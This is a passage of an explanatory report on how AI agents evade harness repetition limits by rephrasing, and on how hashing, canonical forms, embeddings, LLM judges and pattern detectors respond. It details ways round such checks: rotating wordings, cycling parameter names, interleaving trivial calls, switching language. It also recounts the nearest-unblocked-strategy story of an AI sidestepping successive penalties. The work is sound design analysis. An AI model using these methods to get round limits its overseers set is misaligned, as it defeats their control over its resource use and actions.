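# How agents get around repetition limits by rephrasing, and how combined limits respond

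## What a repetition limit counts

A repetition limit is a rule that allows only a set number of acts judged to be the same. Such rules are common where software acts without a person watching each step. Web servers cap how many requests one address may send in a minute, and the programs that run AI agents stop a model from making the same request over and over. Every such rule needs a way to tell whether two acts are the same. An agent can get past the rule by changing how an act looks without changing its effect.

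Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find invoice 4471, from a supplier named Marlow, in an archive that doesn't contain it. The agent searches for "Marlow invoice 4471" twice and gets an empty list both times. The software that runs the agent allows each exact query only twice, so it would block a third attempt. The agent searches for "invoice 4471 Marlow" instead. The software allows this search because the wording is new, and the archive returns the same empty list. Under this rule, the agent can continue for as long as it can produce new wordings.

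Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) describe a real run very like this one in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*. They asked Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, which of two film directors was also a writer and producer, and let its search tool draw only on the single best-matching document. The agent first asked whether John Schlesinger was a writer and film producer, and the search failed. It then asked for the occupations of "director John Schlesinger", and that failed too. It dropped the word "director", failed again, and sent the same query a second time. It sent no query more than twice, so a limit of two calls per exact query would have allowed all four.

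### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

In this report, an agent is a program that chooses actions step by step towards a goal, usually by consulting a language model at each step. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, records the results and enforces limits. A tool call is one request to run a named function with given arguments, such as "search" with the query "Marlow invoice 4471".

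According to *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026), the model writes out a tool's name and arguments, and the surrounding system, or harness, parses that output and runs the tool. A limit on tool calls can work because every call passes through the harness, which can refuse it. But the harness receives the call as text and has to act on it before anyone knows what the call will return.

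"Optimizer" is a broader term than "agent" and covers any process that searches for what scores highest. Examples include an agent looking for an invoice, a training algorithm that adjusts a model towards higher reward, and an organisation working to a target. Any of them can get past a limit without intending to evade it.

### The four parts of a limit

Four settings describe any repetition limit. The key is the feature that determines whether two acts count as the same, such as the exact text of a query or the name of an account. The threshold is the number of acts with the same key that are allowed. The time window is the period over which those acts are counted, and the last setting is what happens when the threshold is exceeded.

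Web engineers use the same scheme under other names. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, calls the threshold a quota and the key a partition key. Under the draft, a server can announce several policies at once, such as 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, and can return error code 429 to a client that exceeds one.

An example in the documentation for the web firewall from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, shows how much a limit's count depends on the key. In the example, the address 10.1.1.1 sends one POST request (the kind that submits data) and two GET requests (the kind that fetches it), and the address 127.0.0.0 sends one POST request. The table adds a threshold of 2 for illustration; the firewall's real minimum is 10.

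| Key | Resulting counts | Effect of a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 3 and 1 | Stops one request |
| Type of request | 2 and 2 | Stops nothing |
| Address and type together | 1, 2 and 1 | Stops nothing |
| One key for everything | 4 | Stops two requests |

The traffic is identical in every row.

The window over which a limit counts can also let repetition through. AWS counts over one, two, five or ten minutes. *tool-loop-guard*, a small programming library for catching stuck agents, counts over a number of recent calls, and its sample code raises an error on the third identical search among the last eight calls. An agent that rotated through four wordings would send each exactly twice in any eight calls, so it could continue indefinitely without triggering the error.

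When a limit is exceeded, an AWS rule can block the request or only count and label it. Barbaste and colleagues found that some coding agents warn the model, others ask the user, and others abort the run.

### Hashing and exact matching

A harness could detect repeated calls by comparing hashes, which is quicker than comparing each new call with the full text of every earlier one. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and a text that differs by even a comma almost certainly gives a different one. NIST, the US standards agency, states in its standard for secure hash functions that any change to a message will alter the digest "with a very high probability".

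Exact-match deduplication means refusing an action, or returning a stored result, when the action's text is identical to an earlier one's. The harness joins the tool's name and arguments into one text, hashes it, and looks up the hash in a table of counts. If the count is below the threshold, the harness runs the call and adds one to the count. Otherwise, it refuses the call or returns the stored result. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent whose harness fingerprints its calls this way.

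A repetition limit can standardize calls before hashing them. *tool-loop-guard* sorts the arguments by name, so two calls that list the same arguments in a different order count as one. The sorted version is a canonical form, a standard version that replaces trivially different versions of an act before they are compared. Sorting the arguments does not remove differences in wording inside the query.

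Hashing also discards any similarity between queries. The digests of "Marlow invoice 4471" and "invoice 4471 Marlow" are no more alike than those of two unrelated searches, so the table of counts can't show that the second query is nearly the same as the first. Any change of wording produces a different digest, so an agent can get past the hash without defeating the hash function. Cryptographers worry about the opposite case, in which someone finds two texts with the same digest.

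### The coarse budget

A coarse budget caps total calls, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), time or money, regardless of the content of each act. It is the limiting case of the same rule as exact matching. Each act a has a key k(a), and a repetition limit allows at most m acts with the same key within the window. Exact matching sets k(a) to the text of a. A coarse budget sets k(a) to the same constant for every act, so it keeps only one count, the total. This is the last row of the table above, and AWS offers it as a setting named CONSTANT. Where the budget is in tokens or money, each act adds the amount it uses to the total instead of adding one.

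The opposite extreme is a key that differs for every act. AWS lists this as one reason a customer's rule may never block anything, because each request gets its own counter, which never goes above one. An exact-text key reaches this extreme when an agent never words a query the same way twice.

Keys that are too broad cause a different problem. AWS warns that if the key is the network address, customers who reach a site through the same proxy server all share a counter, and one heavy user can use up everyone's allowance. A coarse budget has a mild form of this problem, since useful and useless calls both count against it. Bui added fingerprinting because the existing step caps took effect only many steps after an agent had got stuck.

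From here on, the harness in the invoice example allows at most 2 calls per exact query and has a total budget of 20 calls, both counted over the whole run. The budget is realistic, since Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave their question-answering agents the same cap in *CARE-PO*. In one run that they print in full, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task, and the agent hit the cap without giving an answer.

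### Why designers limit repetition

The plainest reason to limit an agent's calls is that each one adds to the processing at every later turn, even if the call was useless, as Ye and colleagues point out. This happens because the result stays in the model's context, the text it processes before every step. If all results have the same length and the agent makes n calls before answering, the model processes the first result n times, the second n − 1 times, and so on down to once for the last, which makes n(n + 1)/2 readings. Ten calls lead to 55 readings, and twenty lead to 210. The effect is weaker in real runs. When Ye and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to use tools sparingly, its calls per question fell by 59%, from 8.26 to 3.42, and the text it processed fell by 67%.

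Runs with repetition also fail more often. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without a pointless repeat across six models. On average, 59.5% of the runs with a repeat failed, against 33.4% of those without. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, since a hard task can cause both looping and failure. There is less doubt that looping runs take more actions. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they took 10.5 more on average.

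Other people bear some of the load. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 failures in 47 agent projects, out of 6,549 scanned, where a loop had no firm bound, and such a loop can tie up a model service as well as run up a bill. An April text of the draft that Polli and colleagues edit, the IETF's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026), gives fair sharing of computing resources as a reason for quotas, next to avoiding overload and charging for use. (The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, develops the internet's technical standards.)

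Limits can also apply to acts that change something each time. An agent that sends a payment, receives no confirmation and sends it again may have paid twice, even if the second payment carries a different note. Lastly, a limit can keep a contest fair. A person allowed three guesses at a random four-digit code has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. With a hundred accounts and three guesses on each, none repeated, the same person has a 3 in 100 chance. The key here is the account name, so opening a new account gets around the limit, as rewording does in the archive.

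### Loops, retries, exploration and rephrasing

A log of the invoice agent's calls could contain four things that look much alike and deserve different treatment.

One is a stuck loop, which Chen and colleagues define strictly as an agent repeating a call with identical arguments and getting back the same observation. In one of their runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked three times for the next unvisited server without marking the one it had been given as visited, so it got the same coordinates each time.

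An agent can have good reason to repeat a call with exactly the same text. If the archive timed out or a clerk is still uploading documents, the second call may return a different result. Chen and colleagues do not count a repeated call as a loop if it returns something new. In the server puzzle, a search that was pointless becomes the right move once the agent has marked the server. But Chen and colleagues' test needs the result of the call, and a harness that refuses repeats must decide before the call runs. Allowing 2 calls per query instead of 1 is a crude way to leave room for a retry.

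Honest exploration changes the text and might turn up something different. If Marlow traded under another name until last year, a search under the old name is worth trying. That search will also fail, because the invoice is not in the archive, but the agent could not have known that beforehand.

From here on, rephrasing means changing an act's surface form (its exact wording, spelling and layout) while keeping its effect, whether or not anyone means to evade a limit. If the archive ignores word order, "invoice 4471 Marlow" cannot find anything that "Marlow invoice 4471" missed. The rephrased search costs as much as a verbatim repeat and puts as much load on the archive, so it complies with the limit but defeats its purpose.

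An exact-text key therefore treats a stuck loop the same as a sensible retry, and empty rephrasing the same as genuine exploration, although the designer would like to stop the loop and the empty rephrasing and allow the other two. Repetition limits also aren't designed to catch some kinds of waste. A model that Ye and colleagues used as a judge found calls that added nothing relevant in 166 of 183 wasteful runs, but close repeats in only 116.

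Some cases are hard to classify even with the whole log. When the agent in the film-director run dropped the word "director", the rewording may have been pointless. But its search tool used only the best-matching document, and a single word can change which document ranks first.

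## When two acts count as the same

Two acts can match in their text, in what they request, or in their effect, and in ordinary use they can match in one way but not another. An exact-text key compares only the text, although the designer of a limit usually cares about the effect.

### Text, meaning and effect

Identical text can have a different effect once the world has changed. A coding agent might run "cargo test", which runs a Rust project's tests, see some of them fail, edit the program, and run "cargo test" again. The second result may well be different, because the agent made the edit to change it. *vtcode-core 0.98.2*, the core library of the coding agent VT Code, includes a loop detector for the agent's older modes. The detector stops an agent that repeats an identical call, but it exempts shell commands. One of the project's tests sends "cargo test" three times in a row and checks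 that no warning appears.

Two requests can also be the same despite different wording. MATH is a collection of mathematics problems, split into one part for training models and another for testing them. The test part includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training part includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found this pair and 78 others like it in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. The two questions are the same, but the longest run of words they share is "How many".

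The hardest case is two different requests that return the same result. If the archive holds neither invoice 4471 nor invoice 4472, a search for either returns an empty list. Different sequences of calls can also produce the same result. In an example from *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, an agent looks up an employee's number with one call and fetches her passport with a second, while a combined tool does both in one call. A key that compares single calls can't match one call with two.

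Let s be the state of the world, such as the contents of an archive. The effect of an act a in state s is the pair E(a, s) = (r, s′), where r is the result the act returns and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Two acts have equal effect in state s if they return the same result and leave the same state, and equal effect everywhere if this holds in every state. If the archive ignores word order, the searches "Marlow invoice 4471" and "invoice 4471 Marlow" have equal effect everywhere. If the archive contains neither invoice 4471 nor invoice 4472, searches for the two have equal effect only until a clerk uploads one of them.

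A harness can work out from a tool's rules, before running anything, that two acts have the same effect in every state. To learn that they have the same effect only in the current state, it usually needs the results. Below, "same effect" means the same in every state unless the text says otherwise.

### The gap between labels and effects

A key k gives each act a label, and the limit allows m acts per label. If several acts have the same effect, the agent can carry out m of them when they all share one label, but m × N when k spreads them over N labels. The agent can therefore evade the limit whenever acts with the same effect have different labels.

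The opposite fault is giving acts with different effects the same label. For example, if the key is the IP address, requests from different customers behind one proxy server share a label. A perfect key would give two acts the same label exactly when their effects are the same. N is largest with an exact-text key and falls to 1 with a constant key.

In the running example, the three words of "Marlow invoice 4471" can be ordered six ways, so a limit of 2 calls per exact query lets the agent send 12 searches without using a synonym. Longer queries allow many more. If a query has ten words, and each has one synonym that the archive treats as equivalent, such as "bill" for "invoice", the agent can write 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions and make 2,048 calls. If the archive also ignores word order, each version can be ordered 3,628,800 ways, and the total exceeds seven billion calls.

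An agent needs only a few synonyms to get past a real detector. Bui's harness warns the model and skips the call if the same fingerprint appears three or more times among the last 20. Ten wordings used in rotation would never trigger the warning, because each would appear only twice among those 20. Four words with one synonym each give sixteen wordings.

To narrow the gap, a designer has to merge labels. Each pair in a synonym table halves N, so a table that covers seven of the ten words leaves 2³ = 8 versions and 16 calls. But if the archive ignores words it doesn't recognise, the agent can add any nonsense word to the query, and only the maximum query length limits N.

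### Canonical forms

A canonical form is the safest way to merge labels. VT Code's detector does much more than sort a call's arguments by name, because its developers had a record of a model that kept reading the same file while changing the parameter names.

The test reproduces the failure with three calls for the first 200 lines of README.md. One call sets "max_lines" to 200, another sets "offset_lines" to 1 and "limit" to 200, and the last sets "chunk_lines" to 200. Comparing the exact text would count these as three different calls. The detector rewrites each call as the same path, starting line and number of lines, so the third call counts as the third repeat and triggers a hard stop. According to a comment in the code, this ensures that the model "can't evade detection by cycling parameter names". The model did use several interchangeable names, but nothing in the code shows that it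 was trying to evade detection.

Such a detector treats two acts as the same only if its developers anticipated the match. This one treats ".", "././" and an empty path as the top folder when an agent lists files. It does not standardise paths when an agent reads a file, so "docs/README.md" and "./docs/README.md" get different labels. Requests for 199 and 200 lines also get different labels.

Some of the detector's rules treat different calls as the same. It drops page numbers from every call, so pages 1, 2 and 3 of a long list look identical. With the limit at three, as in the tests, an agent reading the list in order would hit the hard stop on page 3. The detector also treats a starting position in bytes as a line number, although byte 500 and line 500 are usually far apart.

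Merging two names for one setting can never block a useful call, because the tool defines the names as equivalent. The mistaken merges, such as dropping page numbers, instead rely on a guess about what agents usually do.

### Shared runs of words

Developers of language models have long experience with wider matching because they face a similar problem. They test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. If the training data contains those questions, a model may score highly only because it was trained on the answers. Developers therefore search the training data for benchmark questions and delete any they find, a step known as decontamination. This works like a repetition limit with a threshold of zero, and its filters can also miss rephrased versions.

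The usual filter looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13, and GPT-4's used runs of 50 characters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source language models, reports a scan of the models' training data for runs of eight from 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data matched. The paper notes that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated test questions, so the low rate applies only to copies.

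For the ten-word query, an n-gram rule can cut a careful agent's maximum from 2,048 calls to 512. Suppose the harness refuses any new wording that shares a run of eight words with an earlier one, and still allows each accepted wording twice. Two versions with the same first eight words break the rule, so at most 2⁸ = 256 versions can pass. The agent can reach that number by choosing freely for the first eight words, then using a synonym for the ninth word only when it used one for the first, and for the tenth only when it used one for the second. Every run of eight words then reflects all eight free choices, so any two versions differ in every run.

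N-gram rules also block different acts that share a template. Yang and colleagues give the example of two algebra questions about different theorems, both with the answer options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". A 10-gram filter matches them on the options alone. An agent that sends long, formulaic queries would have the same problem if it searched for invoice 4472 after invoice 4471.

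### The rephrased-samples study of 2023

Yang and colleagues tested how much a filter misses when someone rephrases on purpose. They asked a strong language model, such as GPT-4, to reword each test question without changing its meaning. If the filter still recognised the question, they asked for another version, until one passed or they reached a maximum number of tries. For programming problems, they also changed variable names, translated the code into other languages and inserted code that never runs.

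The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the reworded questions. The score of the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A related model, CodeLlama 13B, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. CodeLlama scored higher than GPT-4 because it had trained on reworded test questions, not because it had become better at programming. The 10-gram filter found none of the reworded questions.

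The study also compared detectors on 100 pairs of original and reworded questions mixed with 100 random pairs. The table gives the F1 scores for questions on US history. An F1 score combines the share of a detector's matches that are correct with the share of real matches it finds, and ranges from 0 for a detector that finds nothing to 1 for a perfect one.

| Detector | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
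|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding, Multi-QA model | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embedding, multilingual model | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding shortlist, then a model as judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The models are now long out of date and the training was extreme, with 16 passes through the reworded questions for MMLU, but the finding about filters has lasted. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates. They define these as training items that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces.

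They then ran the standard filters on the confirmed duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Olmo's developers had already filtered this data, which probably left few easy matches, so the percentages may understate what the filters catch in raw data. Still, most of the duplicates that got past the first filtering also got past these filters.

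These items could be rephrasings of each other without anyone having reworded them to get past a filter. Yang and colleagues had already found rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples written by an OpenAI model. Programmers often write the same small function, usually in different words.

### Embeddings and the distance between wordings

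An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when vectors u and v point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A harness could refuse any query whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold.

The similarity threshold is hard to choose. Yang and colleagues found that questions in abstract algebra resemble each other more than questions in sociology do. A threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 matched many unrelated algebra questions. Among the closest 0.1% of pairs in their data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, so a rule that refused everything above 0.8 would have been wrong about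 15% to 40% of them. An archive with such a rule could wrongly refuse a query for invoice 4472 after one for invoice 4471, because the two queries differ in one digit and would probably have almost the same vector.

Training experiments with Olmo 3 show directly that how similar a training item is to a test item does not determine its effect on the model. When researchers trained the model on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. When they trained it on the items that were closest to MuSR by cosine similarity but were not duplicates, accuracy stayed between 65% and 69%.

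Even examples with the same meaning can affect a model differently in training. With ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies raised accuracy on the copied puzzles from 36.9% to 48.4%. Training on versions that kept the logic but shuffled the clues, swapped the objects and paraphrased the text lowered it to 28.0%.

A threshold has another weakness that no choice of embedding model removes. If the harness refuses any query within distance r of an earlier one, the agent can still repeat an act using as many wordings as it can find that are all more than r apart. Mathematicians call the largest possible number of such wordings a packing number, because it also describes how many balls fit into a space without overlapping.

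For the ten-word query, distance can be the number of words in which two versions differ. The maximum is then a standard quantity in the theory of error-correcting codes, where engineers also want many strings that are far apart. In the table, each accepted version still gets 2 calls.

| Words in which each new version must differ from all earlier ones | Most versions that can pass | Calls permitted |
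|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 72 | 144 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 |

The rule allows fewer calls than the total budget of 20 only when it requires calls to differ in six words out of ten. A rule that strict would also block a search for a different invoice from a different supplier in a different month. These figures are maximums, and an agent that chose its wordings carelessly would get fewer calls.

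No such table exists for embeddings, because no formula gives the positions of a request's different wordings. Paraphrases in one language may lie so close together that only a few get past the limit. But an agent can also change language, and the Multi-QA model in the 2023 study found almost none of the questions translated into Chinese. Switching languages would evade the limit only if the tool treated both languages alike.

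One response is to report a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no. *TRACER* (2026), a method for finding test problems in the training data of code-writing models, sorts matches by how much of the benchmark's content they reveal. This is useful for auditing a dataset, but a harness still needs a threshold for refusing a call, and the packing argument applies to any threshold.

### Patterns over several calls

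A detector can also compare stretches of a run instead of single calls. This lets it notice an agent that alternates between two actions, or one that keeps changing small details while getting nowhere. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, show how much the result depends on the description of each step. They took 30 runs in which a model called DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to fix software bugs, and searched them for loops in three ways:

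- Recording only the name of the tool at each step gave 3 loops.
- Recording the purpose and outcome, such as "edit" or "test run with failure", gave 1.
- Recording a list of numbers for features such as the length of the result, the time taken and whether an error occurred gave 36.

In their main experiment, Yang, Liu and Sun compared numerical descriptions of three consecutive stretches of a run and sent the agent a message when all three were similar. This happened 1,841 times across 1,080 runs. A language model that reviewed each case in context judged 700 of them, or 38%, to be false alarms. Fixing a bug often takes several similar steps in a row, so similarity alone doesn't show whether an agent is stuck.

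Another of their rules, which deals with the "cargo test" problem, treats a repeated failure as a symptom only if the same tool fails with the same error and the agent has changed neither the program nor its environment in between. It therefore checks for a change of state as well as a repeated act. The reviewing model accepted 110 of the rule's 154 alerts, or 71%. The rules look for different problems, so the higher share can't be credited to the state check alone. Such a rule also depends on recognising changes that the agent didn't make, such as a clerk uploading documents.

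Pattern rules also leave gaps. One rule in VT Code's detector stops an agent after five consecutive reads of one file, but only if those reads used fewer than five different sets of arguments. An agent that started its five reads at lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would avoid the stop while reading nearly the same text each time. A search between two reads also breaks the sequence. Another rule compares only tool names and issues a warning when a sequence of them repeats. It would warn an agent that edited the program, ran the tests, made a different edit and ran them again, which is how programmers normally work.

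With so many false alarms, refusing a matched call may be the wrong response. *AgentLoop* (2026) describes a controller that lists what a user's request requires and checks which items the agent has evidence for. The controller uses redundancy as one of several signals to decide whether the agent should continue, answer or stop, and it allows the agent to use a tool again. This avoids blocking useful repeats, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number of calls.

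### A language model as judge

A language model can judge whether two requests mean the same thing. In the 2023 study, this was the only approach that handled copies, paraphrases and translations. Comparing every pair this way is too slow, so developers usually pick out candidates with a faster method first. For *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small language models for robots and similar devices, the developers sent pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a model, then had people inspect the results. A pair counted as a match only if the two items agreed in both meaning and what they tested. People can't inspect every call this way while an agent is running.

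*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used a judge as a live repetition limit. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a problem. To end runs that had got stuck, the software checked for repeated answers whenever the latest unbroken stretch of submissions held three or more. It sent the whole stretch to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which decided whether the submissions were equivalent. If GPT-4o-mini answered "same", the run ended.

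This guard would catch an agent that submitted "one half", "0.5" and "1/2", but an agent could get past it in two ways. On most of the tasks that came with tools, any other tool call between submissions starts a new stretch, so an agent that ran a trivial command after every second answer would never reach three submissions in a stretch. The judge also considers each stretch as a whole, so an agent could alternate between two wrong answers indefinitely and the judge would correctly label them "different" every time. For one benchmark, FrontierMath, the researchers closed the first gap by comparing all the submissions in a run.

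The guard can also treat two different acts as the same. For example, two programs may differ in a single sign that makes one of them correct, and a judge that overlooks the sign would end the run just as the agent had found the answer. McFadyen and colleagues note that the judge's reliability may vary between benchmarks, so the same guard may be stricter on some than on others.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured such errors by labelling 190 pairs themselves. Their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, and wrongly matched at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It did worse when one task contained the other, missing 30.4% of those pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. The near-perfect scores of 2023 came from an easier test, in which each pair was either a rewording or a random combination. Pairs of searches by an agent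 often fall between these two extremes. For example, a search for all of Marlow's invoices contains the search for invoice 4471, and whether it counts as a repeat depends on what the agent has already seen.

People also disagree about borderline cases. Yang and colleagues found two GSM-8K problems about the ages in a family that had the same structure but different names and numbers. Someone who had memorised the method for one could solve the other, but the answers differ. Yang and colleagues left open whether the pair should count as contamination. A better judge would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what the limit is for.

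### Why no general test exists for programs

Many agents can run shell commands and programs they have written themselves. For these acts, the obstacle to a perfect key is mathematical. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

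"Has the same effect as program R" is a property of this kind. The proof for a simple R takes only a few steps. Let R be a program that returns an empty list whatever the query, and suppose a checker could always tell whether another program does the same as R. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q that works as follows:

1. Q runs P on x and throws away the output.
2. Q then returns an empty list.

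Q does what R does if P stops on x, and never returns anything if P runs forever. The checker's result for Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

If a computable key gave two programs the same label exactly when they had the same effect, a harness could test for equal effect by comparing labels. No such test exists, so every computable key for programs in general either splits some programs with the same effect, as an exact-text key does, or merges some with different effects, as a constant key does. The dead code in the 2023 study exploits this weakness. A compiler can remove many instructions that never run, but no compiler can find all of them.

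Limits on time and memory keep real programs from running forever, but they don't give a harness a practical way to tell whether two programs do the same thing. A harness could stop every program after ten seconds, run two of them in copies of the same environment and compare the outcomes. This would show whether they have the same effect in the current state, but the harness would have to run the second program, which the limit was meant to prevent. Checking every possible state is hopeless even for small programs, because a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values.

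A better objection is that most tools accept something much simpler than a program. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them, and some have exact tests for equivalence. If an archive ignores word order and capital letters but otherwise takes a query as written, lowercasing and sorting the words gives a perfect canonical form. Basic regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, also have an exact test. A program can convert each pattern into the smallest equivalent machine of a standard type and compare the machines, although the conversion can be slow. But equivalence is undecidable for some other restricted languages, including general database queries.

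Designers can use this by making a tool narrower. If the archive replaced its free-text search with a lookup that accepts only an invoice number, the 1,024 versions would disappear. Once the harness removed spaces and leading zeros, every request for invoice 4471 would have the same label, and the agent could make it only twice. But the agent could no longer search under Marlow's old name.

An exact test also covers only the tool it was written for. If the agent can list all of Marlow's invoices or open the archive's folder from a shell, it can check again for invoice 4471 without adding to the lookup's count.

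## Why an optimizer moves to the next permitted act

Having a way round a limit doesn't mean that an agent will take it. The best-known argument that it will comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The argument rests on five premises:

1. The optimizer ranks the available acts by a score and takes the highest.
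2. The banned act ranked at or near the top.
3. Similar acts score almost as high, because whatever made the banned act score well is usually true of them too.
4. The ban covers fewer acts than its authors dislike.
5. The optimizer can find the acts that the ban misses.

If all five premises hold, the best remaining act is probably very similar to the banned one, and the designers will dislike it for the same reason. The second premise usually holds because people tend to ban an act after they see an optimizer choose it.

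### A ban that costs 0.1

Suppose the invoice agent scores each next step by how promising it looks. The search "Marlow invoice 4471" scores 10, "invoice 4471 Marlow" scores 9.9, and "invoice no. 4471 Marlow" scores 9.8. Telling the user that the invoice isn't there, which is what the designers want, scores 7. If the designers ban the exact wording of the top search, the agent sends the second search, which scores only 0.1 less. The archive does the same work and returns the same empty list.

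If more wordings follow, each scoring 0.1 less than the last, thirty of them score above 7. The designers would have to ban all thirty to get the agent to report back to the user.

A heavier penalty wouldn't help. Any fine above 0.1 moves the agent to the second search, so a fine of 100 has the same effect as a fine of 0.2. With a fine of 0.05, the top search would still rank first, with a score of 9.95.

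### Patching a goal of human happiness

Arbital illustrates the argument with a story. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI switches to cocaine, and once the programmers have listed all the known drugs, it sets out to invent a new one.

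The programmers then penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do that. After another patch, it plans to pay humans to do it. When the programmers rule out involuntary drugging altogether, the AI plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. The problem seems solved until the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit and thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

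Several of these patches work for a while. With the penalty in place, a harmless act ranks highest among those the AI can find, but the problem returns when the AI can find more. A designer who tests a new ban on today's agent may therefore see it succeed but learn little about how well it will work on a more capable one.

Arbital adds that people often do the same when they expect no punishment for obeying only the letter of a law. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) traces a sequence of patches in US drug regulation. Brand-name drug makers could hold off a cheaper generic copy with successive 30-month delays until a 2003 law allowed only one per application. Another method was to pay the generic maker to wait, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could violate antitrust law. A third was to move patients to a slightly altered product, and bills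 against this were still not law in 2026.

### Where the premises fail

Paul, a commenter on the Arbital page, accepted the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much. He wrote that a system that maximises something minus a list of ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options anyway. A repetition limit already has the form that Paul thought people would avoid, because the agent pursues its task while the harness takes a few acts away.

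Similar acts can score far worse than the banned one. *Antislop* (2025), which describes a method for suppressing words that language models overuse, gives the example of a user who wants an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model assigns "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. A ban on "Tapestry" would ruin the essay. The method's soft ban divides the word's probability by 100 but still leaves it about twenty times as likely as "Mural".

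The party game Taboo can be used to measure how much a ban on words harms descriptions, because players must describe a word without using a list of related ones. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, describe the words on 194 Italian cards. With no ban, about half the descriptions contained a forbidden word. The researchers then made the forbidden words impossible to generate and checked how often the right answer was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses. For Gemma's own descriptions, the share fell from 24.7% to about 17%. For gpt-oss-20b's descriptions, it fell by only one or two points when gpt-oss-20b reasoned first, and rose when it didn't.

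So in language, a substitute is often, but not always, nearly as good. The same experiment also produced a small example of the fourth premise. The software blocked the related words but not the answer, which a Taboo player mustn't say either. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned first, it gave the answer away in 4.1% of descriptions with no block and in 12.4% under one version of the block.

A failed act can also lower an agent's scores for similar acts. An agent that treated the empty list as evidence would lower its score for every wording of the search, and after a call or two, reporting the failure might score highest. An agent that keeps rewording either doesn't know that the archive ignores word order or learns too little from failure. In that case, using results better would help more than another ban.

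The fourth premise fails where people can check every act. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that none of the other eight works like it. Most domains are too complex to check this way. Arbital's example is "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules that has no simple chemical description.

### A hundred rounds of bans

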